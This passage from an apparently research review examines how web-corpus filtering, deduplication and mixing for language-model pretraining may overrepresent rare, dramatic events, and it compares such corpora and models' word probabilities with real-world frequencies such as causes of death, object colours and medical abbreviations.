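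The FineWeb-Edu filter removes a good deal of entertainment. In the researchers' comparison of topics, entertainment and film, travel, and business became less common after filtering, while education became more common, as did history, culture and politics. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also worse at predicting Reddit text than one trained on plain FineWeb. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing among, was 29.9, compared with 23.8 for the plain FineWeb model. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia's mathematics articles, with a perplexity of 9.9 compared with 12.7.

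But school subjects have their own bias towards the exceptional. The filter could give full marks to a clear account of the sinking of the Titanic, but would give few or none to a record of a ferry that arrived on time. Word associations in the two corpora hint that the filter may replace crime news with the wars and diseases studied in school. In a sample of FineWeb, texts that mentioned "man" leaned towards words such as "police" and "said". In FineWeb-Edu they leaned slightly towards "war", "great" and "king", and texts that mentioned "woman" leaned towards "pregnancy" and "cancer". The size of this change is uncertain, because the researchers compared broad topics and did not count reports of crimes or disasters.

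Educational pages could still help by stating outright how common things are. A public health lesson may state that heart disease kills far more people than murder does, and a model could learn this from the page even if the corpus still contains more text about murder.

### What duplicate removal does to a viral story

Copies arise when a crawler revisits a page, several sites carry the same text, or sites reuse standard passages such as legal notices. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, exact copies made up 67% of the documents that had passed the filtering rules. Near-copies made up 23% of the documents left after the exact copies were removed.

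If a thousand websites publish the same agency report of a shark attack, deduplication should reduce it to one document, with no more weight than a report nobody copied. It is the one common step that directly counteracts virality. Most pipelines find near-copies with a method called MinHash. FineWeb's version works as follows:

1. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words.
2. It applies 112 hash functions, which turn each run into a number, and records the smallest number that each function produces. For any one function, two documents share the same smallest number with probability s, the proportion of their runs that they have in common.
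3. It divides the 112 numbers into 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one group.

The probability of a match is therefore

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

If a newspaper prints a 500-word agency story and changes only the first 30 words, the two versions share about 89% of their runs, and the method will catch them 99.9% of the time. If two reporters each write 500 words about the same attack and the only text in common is a 30-word quotation from a witness, their stories share under 3% of their runs, so the chance of a match is practically zero.

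Paraphrased reports of a single event survive deduplication, and a viral event attracts many of them. Deduplication reduces c, the number of copies per article, but not w, the number of articles per event. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even aggressively deduplicated corpora retain paraphrased templates and pages that repeat one another's meaning.

*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) removes repeated passages inside documents, which could catch the witness's quotation but not the rest of the two stories. Semantic deduplication compares meanings. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a model for manufacturing text, represents each document's content as a list of numbers, groups similar documents and removes those whose numbers are too close. Together with MinHash, this removed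 about 80% of the collection.

Semantic deduplication of news might merge fifty accounts of one shark attack. It might also merge reports of fifty different car crashes, because reports of routine events tend to be similar, and this would make common dangers look even rarer. When the DCLM researchers tried the method on general web text, it slightly lowered their models' scores, from 27.5 to 27.1. They suspected that the result depended heavily on which model was used to represent the documents.

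### Why FineWeb keeps copies from different crawls

Removing more duplicates does not always produce a better model. Penedo and colleagues began with 36 trillion tokens of filtered text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. At first they removed duplicates across all the snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest. This left 4 trillion tokens and cut the oldest snapshots by as much as 90%. A model trained on the remaining text did little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

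To find out why, they trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One model used the tenth of the text that had survived deduplication. The other used the discarded text, after they had removed the duplicates within it, and did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Good pages from 2013 had often turned up again in later crawls, and the procedure had kept the later copies and deleted the earlier ones, so the old snapshot was left largely with text that no later crawl had found again.

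The researchers chose to deduplicate each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about a hundred copies can do harm.

FineWeb removes duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot but not across snapshots. A news agency story is therefore reduced to one copy per snapshot, however many sites carry it, but a page that the crawler fetches in 60 snapshots can appear 60 times. Common Crawl returns most often to pages with high link-based scores, so links can still increase how often a page appears, while copying across sites matters less. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of state-media articles built on FineWeb's data, shows how much repetition remains. Its English part contains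 79 million articles from 21 million web addresses, an average of nearly four versions per address.

Two features of the evidence limit what we can conclude from it about virality bias. Penedo and colleagues judged each version of the corpus by scores on tests of knowledge and common sense. These tests don't measure whether dangers or habits appear in realistic proportions, so scores could improve while the corpus's picture of the world became more lopsided. The researchers also point out that duplicates are hard to see in small experiments. When they simulated a collection of 100 identical snapshots, nearly every document in a random sample of 1 billion tokens appeared only once. Their comparisons of deduplication methods used 350 billion tokens, far fewer than a large model reads.

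### Repeating pages according to how many copies existed

For several recent corpora, developers remove copies across all snapshots, record how many they found, and then have the model read some of the surviving pages more than once. *FineWeb2* (2025), the companion to FineWeb for languages other than English, calls this "rehydration".

The open model in *K2-V2* (2025) used a fixed scale for pages from Common Crawl. A page without copies counts once. A page with 2 to 5 copies counts 3 times, one with up to 100 counts 5 times, one with 101 to 1,000 counts 8 times, and anything above that counts 10 times. An invented example shows the effect:

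| What the crawler found | Pages crawled | One copy of each text | With K2-V2's repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drainage report that nobody copied | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One agency story about a shark attack, on 400 sites | 400 | 1 | 8 |
| 50 separately written stories about another attack, on 8 sites each | 400 | 50 | 250 |

Repetition restores some of the agency story's weight, but far less than it had in the crawl. The other attack keeps most of its weight because each of its 50 stories counts 5 times. Coverage of each attack filled 400 pages, yet the model reads about the second attack 31 times as often as the first, only because reporters rewrote the second story instead of reprinting it.

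FineWeb2's developers object that a scale like K2-V2's gives the largest weights to the most copied pages, which they found to be of lower quality on the whole. They set the weights from the results of their own quality rules. For each number of copies n, they measured the proportion of pages r(n) that the rules removed, and compared it with the overall removal rate R. Any number of copies with a removal rate above R gets a weight of 1, and the one with the lowest rate, r_min, gets 10. Those in between get intermediate weights. With straight-line interpolation, the formula is

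weight(n) = 1 + 9 × (R − r(n)) / (R − r_min)

If the rules remove 50% of all pages and the lowest removal rate for any copy count is 30%, then pages with a copy count whose removal rate is 40% get a weight of 5.5. In French and most of the other languages checked, the rules removed both pages without copies and the most copied pages at above-average rates. Being copied therefore raises a page's weight only up to a point, and a very widely copied text may count no more than one with no copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, instead raises weights in proportion to the number of copies, with a cap for very large clusters, which tend to be spam or standard text.

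A copy count is only a loose measure of popularity. K2-V2's developers found that small clusters of copies were usually versions of one page that had changed slightly over the years, such as a staff list, while clusters of 1,000 or more usually contained terms and conditions or disclaimers. A count of 5 may mean that five newspapers carried a story, or that the crawler visited one staff list five times. In the second case, repetition gives the page more weight because it stayed online and the crawler kept returning to it.

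A model can also benefit from only so much repetition. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* describes an earlier study which found that repeating even a small part of the training data could make a model worse at predicting new text.

### Mixing sources

Finally, developers decide how much of each kind of text the model will read. In K2-V2's mixture, English web pages made up about 57%, code 14% and academic papers 4%. Code and papers contain few viral stories, so giving them a larger share reduces the proportion of viral stories in the whole mixture, but not in the web text.

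About 65% of K2-V2's English web text came from pages with at least one copy, but less than 1% came from pages with more than 100 copies. The great majority of the repeated text had therefore spread only moderately, if at all.

Another 16% of the mixture consisted of web pages with questions and answers that a language model had written about them. Roughly three quarters of this material came from pages that had duplicates. A much-copied page could therefore reach the model being trained several times as a web page and again with questions and answers attached.

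Developers often add sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, hoping to improve on web text alone. The DCLM researchers tested a mixture of 67% web text and 33% such sources. The mixture scored higher than web text alone when the web text was only lightly filtered, but when DCLM's own classifier had filtered it, the mixture lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9. Developers who choose their mixture by these scores would have a reason to keep more web text, so more of what the model reads would be text that the web filter selected.

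## How far does the collected text depart from the world it describes?

To measure how far text departs from the world, researchers need to know both how often something happened and how often the text mentions it. Most studies that have both figures use news articles. Gordon and Van Durme used general web text, but for only a few events. Audits of training corpora usually count what is in the text without comparing it with anything outside.

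### Everyday and striking events in web text

Gordon and Van Durme took their phrase counts from web text that Google had gathered around 2006. Besides plane and motorcycle crashes, they looked up car crashes, which make a better baseline because they are so common:

| | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
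| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Relative to car crashes, the text overstated motorcycle crashes about 7-fold and plane crashes about 18,000-fold. The second figure is probably too high, because the real-world count of 83 plane crashes seems to leave out private light aircraft, which have more than a thousand accidents a year in the United States. Including them would bring the ratio below 1,400. The distortion would still be enormous, but its estimated size depends heavily on the real-world count used.

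For some comparisons, the true ratio, or a limit on it, is known without statistics. Nearly everyone has a head and a gallbladder, yet phrases such as "my head" and "her head" appeared 18.9 million times, while the same phrases with "gallbladder" appeared 17,419 times, a ratio of more than 1,000 to 1. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, but "won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race".

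For most everyday conduct, the size of the departure is unknown. In Gordon and Van Durme's counts, "was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, which suggests that people seldom bother to record punctuality. But nobody has counted all the times people were late or on time, so these counts don't show how large the distortion is. Gordon and Van Durme offered their figures to show that reporting bias exists, and said that a full measurement would require real-world frequencies for a wide range of events and properties.

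They also give an example of how such a bias can mislead a machine. Cyc, a long-running project to build a database of common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because every person from that period in its database was famous.

### American deaths and the news

Deaths suit this comparison because governments record nearly all of them and their causes. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with articles published that year by the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. It covers 15 causes: the 12 most common, plus homicide, drug overdose and terrorism. Together they accounted for 76% of all US deaths.

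Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but accounted for 7% of the articles. Homicide and terrorism together accounted for more than half of the articles. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. Despite their different politics, the three outlets' coverage was far more similar to one another's than to the death statistics.

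Acisu (2025), one of the researchers, explains the method in a methods note with the same title. The team searched Media Cloud, a database of online news, for keywords connected with each cause of death. An article counted only if relevant words appeared more than once, which excluded most obituaries and passing mentions. It did not have to report a death, so an article about insulin prices counted towards diabetes.

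Acisu ran three checks:

- **Single mentions.** Counting articles with only one mention often doubled the number of articles or more. It raised the share of Covid-19 in particular, because many articles on schools or the economy mention the pandemic once. The overall pattern changed little.
- **More outlets.** In a collection of over 200 national news sources, cancer and Covid-19 received somewhat more coverage and terrorism slightly less. The collection still looked much more like the three outlets than like the death statistics.
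- **Deaths worldwide.** The team also compared coverage with global deaths in 2021. Malaria and tuberculosis received almost no coverage, and homicide and terrorism were still heavily overrepresented.

None of these checks deals with the breadth of the keywords. The homicide search matched "assault", "shooting", "violent crime" and "killing", so it could pick up robberies and wars. The terrorism search matched "hostage" in the year Hamas attacked Israel and took hostages, but the death count included only the 16 people killed by terrorism in the United States. Acisu says false positives occurred at similar rates for all causes, but these two searches look more prone to them than the one for kidney disease.

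Terrorism's 16 deaths were about 0.0007% of the total, so a ratio of 18,000 implies that it received roughly 12% of the New York Times coverage, which leaves a little over 40% for homicide. If half of the homicide articles were irrelevant, the ratio for homicide would fall from 43 to about 27. If 99% of the terrorism articles concerned other countries, terrorism would still be overrepresented about 200-fold. So both causes of death are overrepresented even if many of the articles are irrelevant, but the figure of 18,000 shouldn't be taken literally.

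### Coverage over two decades

A single year can be unusual, but Isch's *Death in the news* tracks 14 risks month by month from 1999 to 2020 in several major American news outlets. CSSLab, Isch's research group at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the searches covered 823,406 articles.

Heart disease received one article for every 323 deaths, homicide one for every 3, and terrorism 36 for every death. The terrorism figure is this high even though the period includes the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. These ratios are direct estimates of w in the product f × w × c × k, at least for news. The estimate for homicide is about 100 times that for heart disease, and the estimate for terrorism is about 11,600 times that for heart disease, compared with a factor of 500 in the invented example of causes A and B.

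Isch also asked whether newspapers cover a risk more as it kills more people. Deaths and coverage were statistically related, and coverage of Alzheimer's disease followed deaths to some extent, but changes in deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage. A corpus could therefore mislead a model about whether a danger is growing as well as about how large it is.

Isch also found that coverage of sensational risks was more negative and threatening, and in a sample of 1,540 articles it more often discussed laws and policies. Coverage of chronic illness was more neutral and tended to discuss diet, exercise and other personal choices. Balancing the number of articles about murder and diabetes would therefore not remove these differences.

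Older studies agree that media coverage is a poor guide to mortality but differ on how the two are related. Bomlitz and Brezis (2008), in *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media*, found an inverse relationship between coverage and deaths for the risks they chose. In 2003, SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen people but generated over 100,000 media reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity, which killed nearly a million Americans. Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, found practically no relationship, with a rank correlation of −0.02 (a value of 1 would mean that deaths and attention put the causes in the same order).

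Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a cause of death. Pilar and colleagues ranked underlying causes, such as tobacco and diet, instead of diseases. Tobacco was responsible for nearly 16% of deaths and got the least attention. Motor vehicles were responsible for under 1% and got almost six times as much attention as tobacco. But poor diet, which is neither rare nor dramatic, got the most. People evidently like to read about food, and a count of articles about heart disease would miss much of that interest.

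All these figures describe news. A web corpus also contains hospital websites, charity leaflets and patients' forums, which cover heart disease and cancer at length and rarely mention terrorism. It also contains crime novels and true-crime blogs. Developers' quality filters may then raise or lower the share of news. The news studies show that a large part of web text is badly skewed, but homicide could be overrepresented in the whole corpus by much less than 43 times, or conceivably by more.

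### Does negative or moral wording spread further?

The skew described in these news studies arises before readers share anything. Sharing could add to it if people pass on alarming or indignant texts more readily than other texts.

The strongest causal evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait. It routinely tested several headlines for the same story by showing each visitor one of them at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines that visitors saw more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

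These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 views. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, a later analysis of 43,932 Upworthy headlines, reports a larger difference, a 9.9% higher click rate, for headlines with both negative language and words about group identity.

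The result for negative words has held up despite a possible fault in the data. Matias (2024), who helped to publish the Upworthy data, reported that 22% of the experiments might not have been properly randomised. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a fault in the site's page cache probably showed every visitor the same headline for a while, then switched to the next. When Robertson and colleagues removed the suspect experiments, their results barely changed. The same was true of Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), who had also found, in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, that negative emotion words attract clicks. But both teams used the same archive, so their agreement is weak evidence about other sites or later years.

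Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, questioned how Robertson and colleagues had measured tone. Robertson and colleagues had counted words from a dictionary, which can misjudge a sentence whose meaning depends on context. When Reiss and Roggenkamp had two language models rate the headlines instead, negative headlines still drew more clicks, but positive ones no longer drew fewer.

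Clicks, however, leave no text, so evidence about sharing is closer to the question, though most of it is observational. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) studied 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate". Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, after adjustment for factors such as the poster's number of followers.

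Tweets about same-sex marriage tended to get more retweets if they contained positive moral-emotional words and fewer if they contained negative ones. On all three topics, tweets with sad words tended to get fewer retweets.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced Brady and colleagues' finding that tweets with more moral-emotional words are shared more, using the original tweets, and then tested it on six other collections. The relationship appeared in only two of them, and in one of those it disappeared after they adjusted for the same factors as Brady and colleagues. They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that the letters X, Y and Z make tweets spread. The count of these letters predicted wider sharing in four of the six collections, and in five it was a better predictor than the number of moral-emotional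 words alone. With so much data and so many ways to analyse it, a correlation can easily pass the usual statistical tests without meaning anything.

Two of the original researchers, Brady and Van Bavel, tested the association again with new colleagues. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), they applied an analysis fixed in advance to 849,266 messages and found 15% more sharing per word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 19%. This is good evidence that the association recurs, at somewhat over half its original size. It doesn't answer the objection about causes, because pooling observational studies makes an estimate more precise but doesn't show causation.

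The type of content also matters. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that in tweets about Covid-19 research papers, each positive emotional word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words had no clear effect.

Of these studies, the most relevant to web corpora may be *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024), which compares whole articles. Watson and colleagues matched 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post with posts that linked to them. Users shared negative articles 1.91 times as much as other articles, after adjustment for various article features. They shared negative articles 98% more on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter. Results for sport were mixed, and the paper cites earlier work that found the opposite,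 including a Dutch study in which positive articles did better.

If half of all articles were negative and each attracted 1.91 times as many shares as a non-negative one, negative articles would make up 66% of what people share. That shift is substantial, but small compared with the gap between homicide's share of deaths and its share of news.

Popularity may matter more than these studies suggest. The Upworthy experiments compared headlines for the same story, so they could not detect how much more a murder appeals to readers than a case of kidney failure. Watson and colleagues compared different stories, but only by tone. Our World in Data argues that news organisations and their readers are in a feedback loop, in which people click on rare and dramatic stories and outlets that need traffic keep supplying them. If so, popularity causes some of the skew in articles per death, though none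 of these studies measured how much.

### What audits of training corpora count

Sharoff used a statistical model to sort the 8.7 million pages of OpenWebText, the public replica of GPT-2's training corpus, into 100 topics, a finer division than genre. The model found the topics by grouping words that tend to occur together. The largest topic, with 8.6% of the corpus, was crime, and its most typical words included "police", "court" and "officers". In ukWac, the crawl of British sites, the largest topic was music, at 10%, and none of the ten largest was about crime.

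News reports don't explain the difference, because Sharoff's genre classifier labelled only 5% of OpenWebText pages as news, compared with 8% of ukWac. Much of the text about crime may instead come from argumentative pages, which make up a large share of OpenWebText. A filter that removed news sites would leave much of that commentary in place.

Sharoff also shows how raw word counts can mislead. A page about whelks will use the word "whelk" in nearly every sentence, so a few such pages can make a rare word look common. In OpenWebText the programming term "stdclass" is about as frequent as "wonderful". To correct for this, Sharoff caps how many times a single page can count towards a word's total, based on how often the word occurs in other pages that use it. In ukWac this reduced the count for "library" from 375,084 to 277,385, mainly because programming manuals repeat the word.

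The cap would limit the influence of one page that uses the word "murder" fifty times, but not the combined influence of fifty pages that each mention the same murder once or twice, which is the more important problem for virality bias.

Other well-known audits cover larger and newer corpora. Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a cleaned snapshot of Common Crawl. *What's In My Big Data?* compares several corpora, and WebOrganizer sorts web pages by topic and format. Together they describe the text's sources, topics and formats, and how much of it is toxic or duplicated. Topic shares can show that one corpus contains more about crime than another, but not that either departs from the world, because there is no true share of the world that consists of crime.

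Few audits go further, for practical reasons. A program can count web addresses, copies or insults from the corpus alone, and developers need those counts to deal with copyright, quality and offensive output. Comparing the events described in a corpus with those in the world requires an outside record of events and a decision about which country and years it should cover. A crawled page often gives neither a place nor a date, and it may describe several events or be one of a thousand pages about the same event. Researchers have seldom taken on these difficulties in training corpora, apart from work on how often texts mention diseases together with particular demographic groups.

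### What a virality audit would need

A proper audit would start with events that somebody has counted almost completely, such as deaths by cause or crashes of registered aircraft, in a stated place and period. For two kinds of event, A and B, the total distortion is

(pages about A / pages about B) ÷ (occurrences of A / occurrences of B)

A value of 1 would mean that the text keeps them in proportion. The auditors would have to take several more steps to find out where a higher value comes from.

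1. **Identify real reports.** Each sampled page needs a label for whether it reports an actual event, invents one, gives statistics or merely uses the word. Keywords designed for news would do badly here. Our World in Data had to exclude golf from its search for strokes, and its homicide keyword "killer" would also match killer whales and killer deals.
2. **Measure the labelling errors for each kind of event.** Suppose 1,000 pages in a million report a plane crash, and a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would report nearly 11,000 pages and overstate coverage elevenfold. The same error rate would hardly affect a subject that fills a third of the corpus.
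3. **Group pages by event.** This separates the number of independently written articles about each event, w, from the number of copies and replies, c. It would also show whether a high average comes from steady coverage or from a few notorious cases.
4. **Repeat the count at every stage.** Counts from the raw crawl, the filtered text, the deduplicated text and the final mixture, with repeated pages weighted by how often the model reads them, would show which step added or removed the distortion.
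5. **Record popularity separately.** The auditors would need separate figures for links, shares and copies, preferably from before the crawl.

Pages that give statistics deserve their own count, because a model could learn base rates from them directly.

To distinguish virality bias from reporting bias, auditors would have to isolate the effect of popularity by comparing articles that are otherwise alike. They could pair articles from the same newspaper, month and subject, one widely shared and the other hardly shared, and look for both in the corpus. If 1,000 widely shared articles accounted for 300 pages in the final text and their 1,000 counterparts accounted for 150, popularity would have doubled an article's presence.

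Much of the data for such a test already exists. Watson and colleagues counted the shares of 95,282 articles, and open corpora such as FineWeb keep each page's web address, so researchers could check which of those articles the corpora contain. The comparison would cover only four newspapers, two American and two British. Some publishers also now block crawlers, so an article might be missing because of its publisher's policy rather than its popularity. Comparing articles within each newspaper would remove most of this second problem.

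## Do models' word probabilities follow the text or the world?

A model can learn how common something is from how often texts mention it or from sentences that state the figure. The frequency of mentions is skewed in news and web text, but stated figures can correct for this. A model can learn from both, because "the cause of death was" is a different context from "the share of deaths due to murder is". It could therefore overrepresent murder in its stories and still give the right figure when a user asks for it. Stated figures are an incomplete correction, because writers presumably quote alarming statistics more often than dull ones, and much everyday conduct has no published figure.

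*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a commentary on social bias, describes a similar split. Models often pass tests that ask about stereotypes directly but show bias in tasks that don't mention social categories. The commentary argues that alignment training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer, while the biased association still drives its decisions. Findings about stereotypes may not apply to how models handle event frequencies, which researchers have mostly studied through the probabilities models give to words.

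### Breathing, dying and being arrested

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared how often things happen in people's lives with how often web text mentions them and how much probability language models give them. They used American statistics to estimate how many times in a lifetime a person breathes, eats, gets arrested or is murdered. They counted phrases such as "person is eating" in a large collection of web phrases that Google published in 2006, and recorded the probabilities that three models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___".

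The models were further from real life than the phrase counts were. On a measure of divergence where 0 means identical distributions, the text scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77. The models did better than the text on some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, but worse on breathing and thinking. They also exaggerated rare events such as dying more than the text did. BERT's top verb after "The person is" was "killed", with a probability of 7.5%.

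Shwartz and Choi concluded that models amplify the bias in their training corpus. Their comparison can't quite establish this, because the phrase counts came from Google's collection, not from the models' training text. They suggest that BERT overestimated dying because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many entries on dead people. If so, BERT may have reproduced the skew in its training text without amplifying it. The wording "the person is" probably matters too, since it sounds like the start of a police report.

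The models' stories mixed the ordinary with the sensational. When a man turned on a faucet, one model continued with water running in a steady stream, and another with the man's blood spraying everywhere. When a man received a parking ticket, two versions of GPT-2 had him arrested.

Gordon and Van Durme had suggested looking in sentences about surprises for what normally happens. If someone writes that Sally hit a tree with her car "but wasn't hurt", the writer evidently expects crashes to hurt people. Shwartz and Choi added such sentences to a test in which models chose the more likely cause or effect of an event. This usually lowered the models' accuracy, apparently because they handled negation badly.

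### Green bananas

Colours make a cleaner test, because people can say what colour an object usually is. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. Most people know that bananas are yellow, so writers tend to mention a banana's colour only when it isn't yellow.

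Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours. They compared the ratings with phrase counts and with 14 models that had learned only from text. The models' colour predictions matched the text more closely than the ratings. Models that had also learned from pictures did better but still showed some of the bias.

Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, compared colours taken from labelled photographs and from Wikipedia with crowdworkers' ratings. The average rank correlation with the ratings was 0.64 for the photographs and 0.33 for Wikipedia. Wikipedia's most common colour for a penguin was blue, because the blue penguin is a species with its own article. The photographs also had oddities, such as black mice, most of which were computer mice. Zhang and colleagues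 also found that larger models did no better, and concluded that the solution lay in the data.

Much larger models soon changed the picture. Liu and colleagues repeated the colour test with models of up to 540 billion parameters, hundreds of times the size of the earlier ones. This table shows how often each source's top colour was right for the 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots:

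| Source | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Phrase counts from books | 43.9 |
| ALBERT | 34.3 |
| GPT-2 | 40.4 |
| RoBERTa | 42.9 |
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 71.2 |
| GPT-3, five examples | 82.3 |
| PaLM, no examples | 53.0 |
| PaLM, five examples | 80.8 |

The figures for the three small models are generous because Paik and colleagues tried several wordings for each object and kept each model's best result. Liu and colleagues used one wording throughout.

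Larger models matched human ratings more closely, but they did not consistently match phrase counts more closely. From the smallest to the largest version of GPT-3, the correlation with human ratings across all 521 objects rose from 0.25 to 0.62. The correlation with phrase counts rose from 0.42 to 0.57 and then slipped to 0.56. In PaLM, the correlation with human ratings also rose as the model grew, while the correlation with phrase counts fell slightly.

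One possible explanation is the prompt, which began "It is known that most bananas have the color". Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned what "most" implies, and that writers may seldom combine it with unusual colours. If so, the models drew on statements about what is typical rather than on the skewed mentions. They also note that their counts covered only phrases of two or three words, so a large model might have memorised longer passages that give the usual colour. Naming the typical colour is also easier than estimating the base rate of yellow bananas, because a model only has to rank yellow above green.

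### Unlikely and impossible events

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) tested whether five models gave sentences about plausible events a higher probability than sentences about implausible ones, using 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave the plausible sentence a higher probability in pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". They did so less consistently, though still more often than chance, in pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

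The example of the nanny and the boy is more relevant to virality bias because murders and plane crashes are also possible but unlikely. A model that ranks impossible events correctly may still misjudge how unlikely a murder or a plane crash is. Kauf and colleagues also found that a sentence's probability depended partly on its surface features, so sentences with nearly the same meaning could get different probabilities.

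A later study, *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025), found that models can fail even to rate possible events as more probable than impossible ones. It tested them on pairs of sentences in which the impossible one contained a word related to its subject and the possible one did not. For example, an explorer could in principle give a car a parking ticket and a brake couldn't, but brakes are more closely related to cars. All 35 models tested, which had only been pretrained, performed at or below chance on these pairs, meaning they rated the impossible event as more probable at least half the time. The pattern was the same in English and Mandarin.

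The researchers tested a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters at many points in training, and no model of any size scored above chance on these pairs. The sets were small, with 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin, and every impossible sentence gave a lifeless thing a role that only a living thing could fill. Still, the result shows that a sentence can get a high probability because its words relate to the same topic, even if the event it describes could not happen.

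The models may contain information that these probabilities don't reflect. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal representations instead of their outputs. A model represents each sentence as long lists of numbers. The researchers took pairs of sentences, such as one probable and one impossible, subtracted one sentence's list from the other's and averaged the differences over many pairs. This average defines a direction, and they classified new pairs by checking which sentence lay further along it.

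In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method was at least as accurate as sentence probability for every pair of categories, and sometimes far more accurate. It also did better on misleading pairs from the English collection that Michaelov and colleagues used. A model can therefore represent the difference between an improbable event and an impossible one even when it assigns a higher probability to the sentence describing the impossible one. However, the researchers needed labelled examples to find the direction, and they have only preliminary evidence that it affects what a model writes.

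### Medical shorthand on the web and in hospitals

Studies of colours and events usually compare models with a general collection of text, not with the models' own training data. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) avoided this problem by using models whose training corpora are public. They tested whether the models could expand doctors' abbreviations, and estimated how many documents in each corpus used an abbreviation in its medical sense.

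Accuracy followed the text. In a test with 147 meanings of 59 abbreviations, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the estimated number of documents was between 0.56 and 0.72, depending on the model. But when the researchers compared 100 abbreviations in hospital discharge notes with the same abbreviations in Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models, the correlation was only 0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance. Some of the mismatches were enormous:

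| Abbreviation | Meaning | Documents in Dolma | Uses in hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| GBM | glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 204,479 | 1,824 |

Dolma overrepresents glioblastoma about 23,000-fold relative to a normal eye examination (EOMI). The pattern resembles the one in news, though this pair is extreme, and documents and uses are not quite the same unit. Doctors constantly record that a patient is fine, but few of those records reach the web, while people publish research papers and articles about a deadly cancer. Every model tested failed the question about AVSS except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data is secret.

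Popularity may not have caused any of this, because hospitals keep their notes private. The correlation between accuracy and how common an abbreviation is doesn't prove cause either, since common abbreviations may also be easier to guess. One model that had trained further on hospital notes scored 84%, compared with 61% for the model it was built on. The added text seems to have helped, but the test questions came from the same collection of notes, so the model may have trained on the relevant passages. Among four models trained on one corpus, accuracy also rose with size, from 54% in the smallest to 71% in the largest, and the larger models handled rare terms better.

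Jia and colleagues also tested models on 12 disputed medical claims, such as that chelation therapy, a treatment for metal poisoning, cures cancer. When asked directly about the evidence, four general-purpose models rejected the claims in 85% of their answers. When the question assumed the claim was true ("How does chelation therapy treat cancer?"), they rejected it in only 54% of answers and supported it in 31%. With 12 claims and four models, each percentage comes from about 48 answers. The same model could evidently either repeat a claim or refute it, depending on how the user asked.

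The proportion of documents in the corpora that supported a claim predicted the models' support for it better than the number of such documents did. This fits the idea that explicit statements can offset mentions. A false claim that appears often may do little harm if most pages that discuss it reject it.

### Three correct probabilities for one coin

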